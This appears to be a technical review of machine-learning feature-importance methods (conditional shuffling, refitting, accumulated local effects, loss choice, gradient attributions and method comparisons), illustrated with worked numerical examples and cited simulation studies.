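Conditional shuffling and refitting look like different procedures, but Hooker and colleagues prove that they measure the same quantity under squared error if the model returns the true average outcome for every combination of inputs:

shared target = average of (best prediction with the input − best prediction without it)²

The best prediction without the input is an average of the best predictions with it, over the values the input could take when the other inputs are fixed. Removing the input therefore increases the squared error by the variance of those predictions around their average.

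Conditional shuffling compares the outputs for two separate draws of the input, so its score is twice the shared target, just as plain shuffling gives twice the total index when inputs are independent. Hooker and colleagues' theorem omits this factor of two, but their formula for linear models includes it, as does the version of the theorem proved by Reyero Lobo and colleagues. The factor is the same for every input, so the rankings agree.

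For a linear model, the target is

*b*² × (variance of the input that the other inputs can't explain)

where *b* is the input's coefficient. The agreement may not hold for other losses, because the best prediction without the input may no longer be that average.

Hooker and colleagues checked the agreement on ten simulated datasets of 200 cases each. Conditional shuffling and all three forms of refitting ranked the inputs in the same order, up to random variation, with forests, networks and linear models. All four scores fell for the two correlated inputs.

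### The cost for inputs with substitutes

Consider a perfect model *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 0.5*x*₃, in which every input has a variance of 1 and *x*₃ is independent of the other two. The score of *x*₁ depends on its correlation with *x*₂:

| Correlation | Plain shuffling | Conditional shuffling | Refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

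*x*₃ scores 0.5 under either kind of shuffling and 0.25 under refitting, whatever the correlation between *x*₁ and *x*₂. When that correlation exceeds 0.87, conditional shuffling and refitting therefore rank *x*₃ first, although its coefficient is half as large as theirs. Zhu and Apley use a model of this kind to argue that conditional scores can mislead as seriously as extrapolation.

The same thing happens in the ten-input simulation. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the correct conditional scores from the true function. The score of *x*₁ falls from 0.1667 to 0.0332 when its correlation with *x*₂ rises from 0 to 0.9. *x*₁ then ranks below *x*₇, whose coefficient is half as large, and above only the useless *x*₆. Plain shuffling with forests had ranked *x*₁ above other inputs with the same coefficient, whereas conditional shuffling ranks it far below them.

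The reduction can be much larger. In a five-input simulation by Ewald and colleagues, the outcome was X4 + X5 + X4 × X5 plus a little noise, and X4 was a noisy copy of X3. Plain shuffling of the true function would give X4 and X5 almost equal scores, about 4.0 each. The shared target is 2.01 for X5 but only 0.02 for X4, because X3 predicts X4 to within about 0.1. Conditional shuffling and refitting picked out only X5. X4 still adds a little once X3 and X5 are known, because the outcome depends on X4 itself and not on X3, but Ewald and colleagues treat it as adding nothing and so count this result as correct.

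When two features are exact copies, such as the two thermometers that always agree, conditional shuffling and refitting both give a score of zero, even to a thermometer the model relies on entirely. Conditional shuffling changes nothing because the only value consistent with the other thermometer is the real one. A model refitted without one thermometer predicts just as well because it can use the other. An auditor who read either zero as a description of the original model would conclude that it ignores the thermometer it relies on.

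Hooker and colleagues suggest dividing the refitting score by the part of the input's variance that the other inputs can't explain, a correction that Verdinelli and Wasserman developed into a score of its own. For a linear model, this gives *b*² at any correlation. But at a correlation of 0.99 the divisor is 0.02, which multiplies any error in the refitting score by 50. Hooker and colleagues note that the correction is exact only for linear models, and consider it more reliable to remove or shuffle pairs of inputs together and refit.

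### False positives after refitting

The shared-target theorem describes ideal models, but a useless column can affect a real learning algorithm. This matters when an analyst tests whether an input adds anything.

Hooker and colleagues demonstrated the problem by adding noise inputs to a ten-input model. Each noise input had a correlation of 0.7 with one of the original ten but no further connection with the outcome. They trained one forest with the real noise inputs and another with substitutes, then tested whether the first predicted significantly better. A valid test at the 5% level should find a difference in about 5% of trials. They ran 100 trials in each setting:

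- With shuffled substitutes, the rate was well above 5% in many settings, and tended to rise as they added noise inputs.
- With draws from the true conditional distribution, it stayed close to 5%.
- With knockoffs, it also stayed at about 5%.

A likely explanation is that a tree splitting on a noise input still learns something about the correlated real input, whereas a split on a shuffled column is wasted. The noise inputs then seem to improve the predictions although they contain no new information. Hooker and colleagues warn that the problem also affects tests that drop inputs instead of shuffling them. Refitting can therefore rank the inputs sensibly and still be unreliable for deciding which ones matter at all.

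### Accumulated local effects

Zhu and Apley wanted a score that stays near the data without penalising correlated inputs. Theirs works as follows:

1. Divide the input's range into intervals that contain equal numbers of cases.
2. For each case, move the input from the lower end of its interval to the upper end, hold the other inputs fixed, and record the change in output.
3. Join these changes end to end, taking one from each interval, to form a curve across the whole range. Repeat until every change belongs to a curve.
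4. Calculate the variance of the heights of all the curves, after shifting them so that they meet near the middle of the range.

No case moves further than the width of its interval. The method needs two predictions per case for each input, about as many as two shuffles require, and no second model.

If the input doesn't interact with the others, all the curves are the same and the score is the variance of the input's own term. In the model *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 0.5*x*₃, the scores are 1, 1 and 0.25 however correlated the inputs are. Plain shuffling of the true function gives the same ranking.

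Interactions make the curves differ. One of Zhu and Apley's examples is

*f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2(*x*₁ − ½)(*x*₂ − ½)

with independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The slope in *x*₁ is 2*x*₂, so it ranges from 0 to 2 and averages 1. Averaging the changes within each interval before joining them gives a single curve with a variance of 0.083. Keeping the curves separate gives 0.111, which equals the total index. The difference of 0.028 comes from the interaction.

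The result depends on which changes the analyst joins. The simplest rule joins the smallest change from each interval into one curve, the second smallest into another, and so on. In a forest, whose output has many small irregular jumps, this rule puts the low jumps in one curve and the high jumps in another, which inflates the score. Zhu and Apley's second rule joins changes from cases whose other inputs are similar, so the irregularities partly cancel.

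They report that their scores agree closely with plain shuffling when the model extrapolates well, and are closer than plain shuffling to the correct values when it extrapolates poorly. This is good evidence that the method removes extrapolation error. But the correct values are based on their view that an input's score shouldn't depend on its correlations, so the comparison can't test whether that view is right.

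The scores also reflect any arbitrary choice made in training. For the thermometer model 2*x*₁ − *x*₂, they are 4 and 1 times the variance of the reading, which ranks the two features in the same order as plain shuffling. When the features are exact copies, changing one by even the smallest step while holding the other fixed creates an input that never occurs in the data.

Borgonovo and colleagues tested two simpler indices that use the same small steps. The first is half the average squared change across an interval. In the ten-input simulation, both its values and its ranking were far from the correct conditional ones, partly because it squares the changes before adding them up, so its value shrinks as the intervals get narrower. For an input between 0 and 1 with a coefficient of 1, it is 0.005 with ten equal intervals and 0.00005 with a hundred, whereas the total index is 0.083 if the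 inputs are independent.

The second index divides each change by the width of its interval, averages the squares of the results, and multiplies that average by the ratio of the input's variance to the outcome's. It scored *x*₁ and *x*₂ the same as *x*₃, *x*₄ and *x*₅ despite the correlation of 0.9. These equal scores match the coefficients but not the conditional target. Because the index averages squared slopes, it would presumably overrate an input whose effect is a small ripple with steep slopes, as other derivative-based scores do.

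### True to the data or true to the model

Whether these results count as failures depends on what the score is for. Scores that are true to the data suit a scientist who uses the model as a stand-in for the real relationship, while scores that are true to the model suit an auditor who examines the model's function as it is.

Strobl and colleagues argue for the first view with a study of hospitals. Hospitals with more complications after surgery also have more deaths, but the association disappears among patients who are equally ill, because some hospitals treat more serious cases. Once a model accounts for how ill the patients are, the complication rate adds little or nothing, so a conditional score close to zero is correct.

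Zhu and Apley defend the second view. In a linear model, raising *x*₁ by one unit changes the output by the same amount whatever its correlation with *x*₂, so they see no reason for the correlation to reduce *x*₁'s importance. They add that a correlation in past data may not last. If a factory's temperature and pressure have always risen together but an engineer can now set them separately, the effect of each one matters.

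Conditional Shapley values can credit inputs the model doesn't use, as they did with body mass index in the mortality model. For example, if *f* = *x*₁ and *x*₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with *x*₁, the average squared Shapley values are 0.39 for *x*₁ and 0.20 for *x*₂. This is one objection to scores that are true to the data, and Zhu and Apley cite Janzing and colleagues (2020), among others, for it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues, who favour learning about the data, also object to conditional Shapley values because they credit inputs that add nothing once the others are known. Conditional shuffling avoids the first objection because it gives an unused input a score of zero, but it can also give a near-zero score to an input that the model does use.

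Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept that how to treat correlation depends on the purpose. For example, the number of rooms and the floor area carry overlapping information about a house's price. Someone who wants to know what each adds to the other should discount both for the overlap, but someone who wants to know which are useful for prediction should not.

Conditional scores are therefore only a partial repair. They remove errors caused by extrapolation, but they also measure a different kind of importance. The fall from 0.1667 to 0.0332 comes entirely from that difference, because the true function is known exactly and there was no extrapolation error to remove. Hooker and colleagues likewise write that their alternatives imply a different notion of importance. Accumulated local effects come closer to repairing plain shuffling, because they keep its notion of importance and change only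 where the model has to predict.

Neither view makes the scores causal. Zhu and Apley mention sailors whose citrus consumption predicted whether they got scurvy. Boiled citrus juice didn't protect them, because boiling destroys the vitamin C that prevents the disease.

### What a nonzero score implies

Suppose the outcome equals *x*₁, a second input *x*₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with it, both have a variance of 1, and a poorly trained model returns 2*x*₁ − *x*₂. Once *x*₁ is known, *x*₂ adds nothing. Its scores are:

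- plain shuffling: 1.8
- conditional shuffling: 0
- refitting: −0.2, if the new model learns to return *x*₁

Only conditional shuffling gives *x*₂ the correct score for the data, which is zero. Among cases with the same *x*₁, a case's own *x*₂ is no more informative than another's, so shuffling *x*₂ among them leaves the average loss unchanged, however bad the model is. Refitting gives a negative score because the refitted model is better than the original.

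Ewald and colleagues prove that a nonzero score from conditional shuffling implies a conditional association between the input and the outcome, whatever the model. A nonzero score from refitting implies the same only if the models with and without the input are both the best possible. A nonzero score from plain shuffling implies a marginal association if the input is independent of the other inputs among cases with the same outcome, which is rarely realistic.

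Reyero Lobo and colleagues, who instead link plain shuffling to conditional association, show that this assumption also implies a conditional association.

| Method | A nonzero score implies | Provided that |
|---|---|---|
| Plain shuffling (Ewald and colleagues) | Marginal association | The input is independent of the others given the outcome |
| Plain shuffling (Reyero Lobo and colleagues) | Conditional association | The predictor is ideal and any noise is additive |
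| Conditional shuffling | Conditional association | The replacement values follow the true conditional distribution |
| Refitting | Conditional association | Both models are the best possible |
| Accumulated local effects | The model's output responds to the input | No condition, but it shows nothing about the outcome |

Conditional shuffling has a second safeguard. An accurate model ignores a useless input, so changing that input's values has no effect, even if the replacement values are wrong. With enough data, a useless input scores zero if either the model or the method of drawing replacements is accurate, a property Reyero Lobo and colleagues call double robustness.

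A score of zero is harder to interpret, because an input can be associated with the outcome and still score zero under every method in the table. Under squared error, the best model predicts only the average outcome, so it does not use an input that affects the spread of outcomes but not their average. Ewald and colleagues show that a zero from conditional shuffling or refitting does rule out a conditional association if the model predicts the probability of every outcome as well as possible and the loss is cross-entropy, which penalises assigning a low probability to what happened.

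Estimated scores are almost never exactly zero, so these rules need a statistical test. For conditional shuffling, Reyero Lobo and colleagues mention the sign test, which compares the loss on each held-out case before and after the replacement. If the input is useless, the loss should rise in about half of the cases where it changes. A rise in 560 of 1,000 such cases would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

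## How does the choice of error metric change the ranking?

Permutation importance averages the change in loss over many cases, so an input's rank can depend on how the loss weighs a few large errors against many small ones. Suppose a perfect model *f* = *x*A + *x*B has two independent inputs. *x*A is 10 in 1% of cases and otherwise 0, while *x*B is 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability.

| Loss | *x*A | *x*B | Ranked first |
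|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.98 | 0.5 | *x*A |
| Absolute error | 0.198 | 0.5 | *x*B |

Shuffling *x*A changes only about 2% of the predictions, but by 10 each, while shuffling *x*B changes half of them by 1. *x*B therefore ranks higher by absolute error, but *x*A ranks higher by squared error, because squaring turns the 10 into 100 and leaves the 1 unchanged. The squared-error ranking is more useful if one error of 10 does far more harm than ten errors of 1. If they do equal harm, absolute error is the better guide.

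Switching between mean squared error, its square root and *R*² does not change how the inputs rank within one model, because each metric is a fixed function of the others.

The same disagreement arises when comparing whole models. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) shows with constructed data that mean absolute error and root mean squared error can rank models differently when very large errors are fairly common.

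Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2025), in *AICO*, seem to have found the opposite. They trained a neural network on simulated data with 19 inputs, replaced each input with a reference value such as its average, and recorded the change in loss for each case. Switching from squared to absolute error changed the sizes of the scores but not the ranking. However, their score is the median change across cases, not the mean. In a perfect model, the change in squared error is the square of the change in absolute error, and squaring doesn't alter which case is in the middle, so the two rankings have to agree. This network was nearly perfect, with an *R*² above 99%, so we can infer little from the result about scores that use the mean.

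Using the median instead of the mean can change the ranking of inputs. In the same simulation, one input had a coefficient of 6 and followed a bell curve, and another had a coefficient of 5 but took extreme values more often. Their median scores were 15.8 and 12.9. Permutation importance, which uses the mean, ranked the second input higher, as the linear-model formula predicts, with scores of 72 and 83 for the true function. A rare input can also have a median score of zero, as *x*A does, because shuffling it leaves 98% of predictions unchanged.

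### Scoring with a loss the model wasn't trained on

Because squared error favours predicting averages and absolute error favours medians, scoring a model trained on the first with the second can give an informative input a negative score. Suppose *x* is 0 or 1 with equal chance:

| *x* | Outcomes | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 (70%) or 0 (30%) | 7 | 10 |
| 1 | 7 (70%) or 17 (30%) | 10 | 7 |

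The best model under squared error predicts 7 for one value of *x* and 10 for the other. Shuffling *x* swaps these predictions in half of the cases, which raises the mean squared error by 4.5. But it lowers the mean absolute error by 0.6, because each swapped prediction equals the median outcome for the actual value of *x*. A model trained on absolute error would predict these medians from the start, so shuffling *x* would raise its mean absolute error by 0.6.

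Giesecke and colleagues advise choosing a loss that measures the aspect of prediction quality that matters, and using the training loss by default. The loss can be a sum of money, such as the cost of lending to someone who doesn't repay.

### Accuracy and log loss

In classification, the choice of metric can determine whether an input appears to matter at all. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model predicts the right class, while log loss (cross-entropy) also depends on the probability the model gave that class. Suppose a yes-or-no input is evenly split, and the model correctly gives class 1 a probability of 0.6 for one value and 0.95 for the other. The model predicts class 1 either way because both probabilities are above 0.5, so shuffling the input doesn't change accuracy, and its importance by that metric is 0. Shuffling does increase the expected log loss, because it gives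 some cases the wrong probability.

The log loss does change. Its expected value rises by 0.56 when the true probability is 0.6 and the model returns 0.95, and by 0.33 when the true probability is 0.95 and the model returns 0.6. Shuffling causes each mistake in a quarter of cases, so the importance score is about 0.22.

Retraining without the input would still show it as unimportant for accuracy, because the new model would predict class 1 for everyone and be just as accurate. Raskutti and colleagues define an input's predictive relevance, for a given loss and class of models, as the rise in the lowest achievable average loss when a model can't use that input. By that definition, this input is relevant for log loss but not for accuracy.

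The choice of error metric can reverse the ranking of two inputs. Suppose two clinics of equal size use the same model. At one, *x*₁ moves the predicted probability between 0.6 and 0.95. At the other, *x*₂ moves it between 0.45 and 0.55, so only *x*₂ changes the predicted class.

| Score | *x*₁ | *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy | 0 | 0.025 |
| Rise in log loss | 0.111 | 0.005 |

The accuracy ranking also depends on the threshold. If the clinics predicted class 1 only when the probability exceeded 0.8, *x*₁ would score 0.0875 and *x*₂ would score 0.

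Metrics often agree in less contrived cases. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* compares accuracy with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case from class 1 gets a higher predicted probability than one from class 0. Leaving out the first of two simulated inputs lowered accuracy by 0.136 and AUC by 0.105, while leaving out the second lowered them by 0.236 and 0.221, so both metrics ranked the second input higher. The paper also scores 13 groups of features of 611 HIV viruses by how well they predict whether an antibody neutralises the virus. Both metrics put the same five groups at the top, but the sizes of the scores and their *p*-values differed greatly. These scores compare the best predictors with and without a group, so they don't show how often the two metrics would agree on permutation scores.

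### Unbalanced classes

Accuracy is least informative when one class is rare. *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests* (Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix, 2013) explains why. If only 5% of people in the data are ill, the trees in a forest predict "healthy" for almost everyone. Shuffling a relevant input rarely gives a healthy person the combination of values that a tree requires to predict illness, so it adds few errors among the 95%. It also makes the trees miss some ill people they had recognised, but those cases make up at most 5% of the average.

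They proposed replacing the rise in each tree's error rate with the fall in its AUC, which gives both classes equal weight. To compare the two scores, they simulated data with 65 inputs:

- five whose averages differed between the classes by 1 standard deviation
- five that differed by 0.75
- five that differed by 0.5
- 50 noise inputs with no difference

The smaller class made up between 1% and 50% of the cases, and the datasets had 100, 500 or 1,000 cases. The researchers generated 100 datasets for each combination except 1% with 100 cases, and grew forests of 1,000 trees. They judged each method by the chance that a relevant input scored higher than a noise input.

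With balanced classes, the error-rate and AUC scores did about equally well. As the classes became less balanced, both got worse, but the error-rate scores did so faster. When the smaller class made up only 1% of 500 cases, or five cases, the error-rate scores separated relevant inputs from noise no better than chance, while the AUC scores still carried some information. Imbalance did little harm in easier settings. With 1,000 cases, for example, it hardly affected either method until the smaller class fell below 10%.

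Janitza and colleagues got similar results on real data, using 2,613 sites in plant RNA, about half of which the plant edits. Each site was described by 43 inputs. They added a shuffled copy of every input as noise and randomly discarded edited sites to unbalance the classes. Both methods separated the real inputs from the copies perfectly when edited sites made up 40% or more of the data. At 30%, the AUC scores were clearly better, and the gap was widest between 15% and 5%.

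The AUC version corrects only the scoring, so the trees still favour the larger class. Nam and Han (2023), in *Random Forest Variable Importance-based Selection Algorithm in Class Imbalance Problem*, tried to correct the bias in the trees too, by repeating cases from the smaller class until the classes were equal in size. They simulated 100 datasets with 15 relevant inputs and 15 noise inputs, averaged the scores, and counted how many relevant inputs fell in the wrong group (strong, moderate, weak or noise). With 50 cases and a class ratio of 20 to 1, accuracy scores misplaced eight relevant inputs, AUC scores misplaced six, and AUC scores with repeated cases misplaced none.

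With 250 or more cases, every method ranked all the inputs correctly, but averaging over 100 datasets removed most of the noise that an analyst with one dataset would face. Repeating cases before growing the forest also puts copies of the same case in a tree's training and held-out data, so the held-out scores no longer fairly measure performance on new cases.

Janitza and colleagues still recommend the error-rate version for someone who wants to know how many more mistakes a forest would make without an input. Klingwort, Leach and Burger (2026), in *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing*, found that accuracy was the most commonly reported metric in studies that classify satellite and aerial data. The largest class's share of the data explained 61% of the variation in accuracy between studies.

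The error metric can also affect an importance ranking indirectly, if the analyst uses it to choose the model. In *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of models for biomedical tables, replacing AUC with log loss changed which model was best on 28 of 48 datasets. The two metrics agreed less when the classes were unbalanced.

### Differences and ratios

The difference and ratio versions of permutation importance always agree within one model, but they can rank inputs differently once an analyst averages scores over several models, as in cross-validation, which trains a model on each of several overlapping parts of the data. Suppose one model has a loss of 1 and another a loss of 10:

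| | Shuffled loss, first model | Shuffled loss, second model | Average difference | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 6 | 10 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Input B | 1 | 18 | 4 | 1.4 |

The ratio gives more weight to the accurate model, where an extra error of 5 is a sixfold increase.

Fisher and colleagues chose the ratio because it allows comparisons between problems with different scales. Recording house prices in thousands of dollars instead of dollars divides a difference in squared error by a million but does not change the ratio. They acknowledge that the difference is more stable when the starting loss is small. In the example with *x*A and *x*B, the model is perfect, so the ratio requires dividing by zero. Adding noise with a variance of 0.01 to the outcome gives *x*A a ratio of 199, and doubling that variance lowers the ratio to 100, although the model is the same. Dividing the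 difference by the variance of the outcome, which they also suggest, removes the units without this instability.

### Scores that don't need true outcomes

A lender may wait years to learn who defaults, but it can immediately measure how much shuffling income values changes the predicted risk. Fisher and colleagues cite work by Datta and colleagues that measures this change in predictions, regardless of how the loss changes.

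Scores based on error and scores based on output can rank inputs differently when the model is wrong. For a linear model with independent inputs that each have a variance of 1, they are

- rise in squared error: 2 × (model's coefficient) × (true coefficient)
- mean squared change in output: 2 × (model's coefficient)²

Suppose the outcome is *x*₁ + 0.4*x*₂, but the model returns *x*₁ + 1.2*x*₂. The error-based score is 2 for *x*₁ and 0.96 for *x*₂. The output-based score is also 2 for *x*₁ but 2.88 for *x*₂, which now ranks first. The model's coefficient on *x*₂ is too large, and much of the effect of *x*₂ on the output makes predictions worse, so its error-based score is much lower. A large gap between the two scores is a useful warning that the model may be misusing an input.

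Comparing the model's predictions before and after shuffling, without using the outcomes, still requires a choice of metric. In the classification example, shuffling the input that moves the probability between 0.6 and 0.95 changes the probability by 0.175 on average but never changes the predicted class.

### Which output to differentiate

Gradient-based scores raise a similar question, since a classifier has several outputs to differentiate. The simplest classifier computes one raw score, called a logit, and converts it to a probability:

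*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−logit))

By the chain rule, the derivatives for each input are

- probability: *p*(1 − *p*) × (slope of the logit)
- log loss, if class 1 occurs: −(1 − *p*) × (slope of the logit)
- log loss, if class 0 occurs: *p* × (slope of the logit)

Within a single prediction, the multiplier *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for every input, so using the derivative of the probability instead of the logit can't change how the inputs rank by size, but it can change a global ranking. Suppose that in 90% of cases *p* is 0.99 and the logit has a slope of 1 in *x*₁ and 0 in *x*₂. In the other 10%, *p* is 0.5 and the slopes are 0 and 2. The mean absolute derivatives of the logit are 0.9 for *x*₁ and 0.2 for *x*₂, but those of the probability are 0.009 and 0.05. The ranking reverses because the probability saturates in confident cases, which gives them little weight in the average.

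If the predicted probabilities are correct, the signed derivatives of the log loss average zero for every input, because the contributions from the two possible classes cancel. Their average absolute size is exactly twice that of the probability's derivatives, so both averages rank the inputs the same way.

With several classes, even the ranking for one prediction can reverse. The network then has a logit for each class, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the derivative of a class's probability, which is

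(its probability) × (slope of its logit − average slope of all the logits, weighted by probability)

Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.5. Raising the picture's brightness raises every class's logit at a rate of 4, while more pointed ears raise only the cat logit, at a rate of 1:

| Derivative of | Brightness | Ears |
|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | 4 | 1 |
| Cat probability | 0 | 0.25 |
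| Log loss, if it is a cat | 0 | −0.5 |

Brightness ranks first by logit although it has no effect on any probability.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the inputs to every logit can change the logits' derivatives arbitrarily while leaving all the probabilities and losses unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier. Such an alteration badly distorted the heatmaps computed from logits but did not change those computed from probabilities.

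Logit maps of ordinary networks still often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also capture something about what images of each class look like. In their experiments, training a network to capture this better made its maps clearer. That would explain why the maps look sensible, but they may then show what is typical of a class more than why the network chose one class over another.

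A heatmap computed from a class's probability depends on the competing classes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves this for Grad-CAM, which builds heatmaps from derivatives at a late layer of the network. The probability heatmap is a weighted sum of the differences between the target class's logit heatmap and those of the other classes. Subtracting the other classes' heatmaps can remove regions that belong to another object in the picture.

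Researchers disagree about whether probabilities or logits work better in practice. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, especially for methods that average along a path, such as integrated gradients, but make an exception for methods that suffer from saturation. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that path-averaging methods did better with logits, and that the results of plain gradient methods varied markedly between the two. Even if logit-based attributions locate a decisive region well, the theoretical objection remains, because an altered network could still make the same predictions and have a different logit map.

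Lerma and Lucas also tried the logarithm of the probability. For ordinary Grad-CAM, the maps were almost the same as those from the probability itself. The formulas predict this, because at any one input the two sets of derivatives differ only by a common factor. A method that averages along a path combines points with different factors, and its maps did differ.

Differentiating the gap between two logits avoids both problems. Any function added to every logit cancels out, and the gap doesn't level off just because the probability is close to 1. In the example, if "dog" is one of the other classes, the cat logit minus the dog logit has a slope of 0 in brightness and 1 in ears. However, the analyst has to choose the alternative class, and a different choice may produce a different ranking.

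## What have direct comparisons of the three families found?

Ecologists made some of the earliest direct comparisons in the early 2000s, using small neural networks. Gevrey and colleagues trained a network to predict how densely brown trout nest in a stream from the stream's characteristics, and applied seven methods to it, none of which shuffles an input. They found partial derivatives the most useful because these gave the most complete results. The profile method, which draws a curve for each input, came next. The Perturb method, which adds noise to one input at a time, and a method that calculates importance from the network's weights both sorted the inputs well but were unstable. Methods that add or remove inputs step by step did worst.

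These judgments are more about usefulness than accuracy. Nobody knew how much each stream characteristic really mattered, so the study couldn't show which ranking was right.

Dedecker, Goethals and colleagues (2005) compared the partial derivatives, weights, Perturb and profile methods on a network that predicted the abundance of a freshwater shrimp from 24 river measurements. All four methods ranked the measurements in a similar order. Partial derivatives separated the major inputs from the minor ones more sharply, as expected from a score that squares the slopes.

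### Simulated data with a known ranking

Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, objected that real data can't reveal which method is correct. They repeated the comparison on simulated data in which they had set the importance of each input. The connection-weight method, which Olden had helped propose two years earlier, did best. Its rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ones, compared with 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods. It was the only method that consistently ranked every input correctly. The others found only the first few important inputs, or none. Garson's algorithm, the most common method in ecology at the time, did worst.

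Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, criticised the design of most earlier comparisons and ran a new simulation, in which Garson's algorithm beat connection weights in every sample.

The two methods differ mainly in how they treat signs. The connection-weight method multiplies the weights along each route from an input to the output and adds up the products. Garson's algorithm, as Pizarroso and colleagues describe it, uses the absolute values of the weights and then rescales the totals. Take again the small network with hidden units *h*₁ = max(0, 2*x*₁ + *x*₂) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − 3*x*₂), and output 3*h*₁ + *h*₂:

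| Score | *x*₁ | *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Connection weights | 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 | 3 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = 0 |
| Garson's algorithm, before rescaling | 6 + 1 = 7 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

The zero for *x*₂ is correct where both hidden units are active, because the output is 7*x*₁ there. Where only one unit is active, the output rises or falls by 3 for each unit of *x*₂. The connection-weight score is therefore the derivative the network would have if every unit were always active. In a network with linear units, which never switch off, the score equals the input's coefficient. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* notes that an analyst can read the contributions directly from such coefficients. The method should do well on data where each input consistently moves the output in one direction, and badly where an input's effect changes direction. Garson's algorithm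 can't miss an input through cancellation, but it gives *x*₂ almost as much credit as *x*₁ even where *x*₂ has no effect.

Pizarroso and colleagues give an example that supports this reading. In a network that classifies iris flowers, the connection-weight scores for one species resembled the signed averages of the derivatives, while Garson's scores resembled the averages of their squares. The dispute between Olden and Fischer therefore looks much like the choice between signed and unsigned averages of derivatives. A simulation can settle that choice only for the kind of relationship it includes.

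Pizarroso and colleagues also argue that connection weights depend heavily on a network's structure and its random starting weights. They trained 50 networks at each of three sizes (1, 10 and 20 hidden units) on their simulated data, and found that derivative scores barely varied once the networks had enough units to predict well. However, they were testing their own derivative software, on a function of only three inputs. In networks with many correlated inputs, the starting weights can still affect the derivatives after training.

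Shuffling appeared later in this line of research. *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance* (2007) randomises each input of a neural network in turn and measures how much predictive ability the network loses. It also tests the method on simulated data.

### Single inputs and sets of inputs

Ancona and colleagues compared occlusion and gradient methods using a property they call Sensitivity-*n*. A method has this property for a given *n* if, for every set of *n* inputs, the scores add up to the drop in output when those inputs are all set to zero. Occlusion has it for single inputs by construction. Integrated gradients, which averages slopes along a path from a baseline, has it for the full set of inputs if the baseline is zero.

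Two simple functions show how each method fails elsewhere. Both inputs equal 1:

| Function | Inputs removed | Real fall in output | Sum of occlusion scores | Sum of integrated gradients scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) | *x*₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) | both | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *x*₁*x*₂ | *x*₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| *x*₁*x*₂ | both | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Occlusion misses the joint effect of inputs that can replace each other, and it counts the product of two inputs twice. Integrated gradients produces attributions that sum to the correct total, but they don't correctly predict the effect of removing one input.

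To measure how much this matters in trained networks, Ancona and colleagues removed random sets of inputs and correlated the change in output with the sum of those inputs' scores. They drew 100 sets from each case, at sizes from one input to about 80% of the total, and averaged the correlation over about a thousand cases per dataset.

Occlusion was better at identifying the few most important inputs. For larger sets, the recommended methods are integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a faster related method that replaces the slope at each unit with the unit's average slope between the baseline and the actual input. DeepLIFT usually approximated integrated gradients closely, but it failed on a network that multiplies signals together. In one small network for classifying digits, gradient times input gave results closer to occlusion's than the other gradient-based methods did, probably because the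 network's slopes changed little between zero and the actual values.

The test has two limitations. Correlation ignores scale, so a method whose scores are all ten times too large can still get a perfect result. The test also uses random sets of pixels, which are scattered across the image, whereas the objects in a photograph fill connected regions. A method could therefore do well on the test and still estimate poorly the effect of covering a face.

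### How often the rankings disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explain individual predictions. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared most about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. Nearly all thought the raw scores from different methods weren't comparable.

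Krishna and colleagues built six measures of agreement from these answers. Suppose one method scores a loan applicant's income at +5, debt at −4 and age at +3, while another gives +6, −2 and −3. For the top three inputs, the measures are:

| Measure | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top inputs in common | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share in common and in the same position | 0.33 |
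| Sign agreement | Share in common with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the same order | 0.67 |

They then compared two perturbation methods, LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP), with four gradient-based ones: plain derivatives, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The study includes neither permutation importance nor plain occlusion, so it provides only indirect evidence about them.

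On a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, with seven inputs per defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Plain derivatives agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with integrated gradients, but the first two methods disagreed strongly with the last two. The first two measure how sensitive the output is to each input, while the last two measure how much each input contributes to the output. Much of the disagreement among gradient-based methods may therefore come from measuring different things, and both rankings could be correct.

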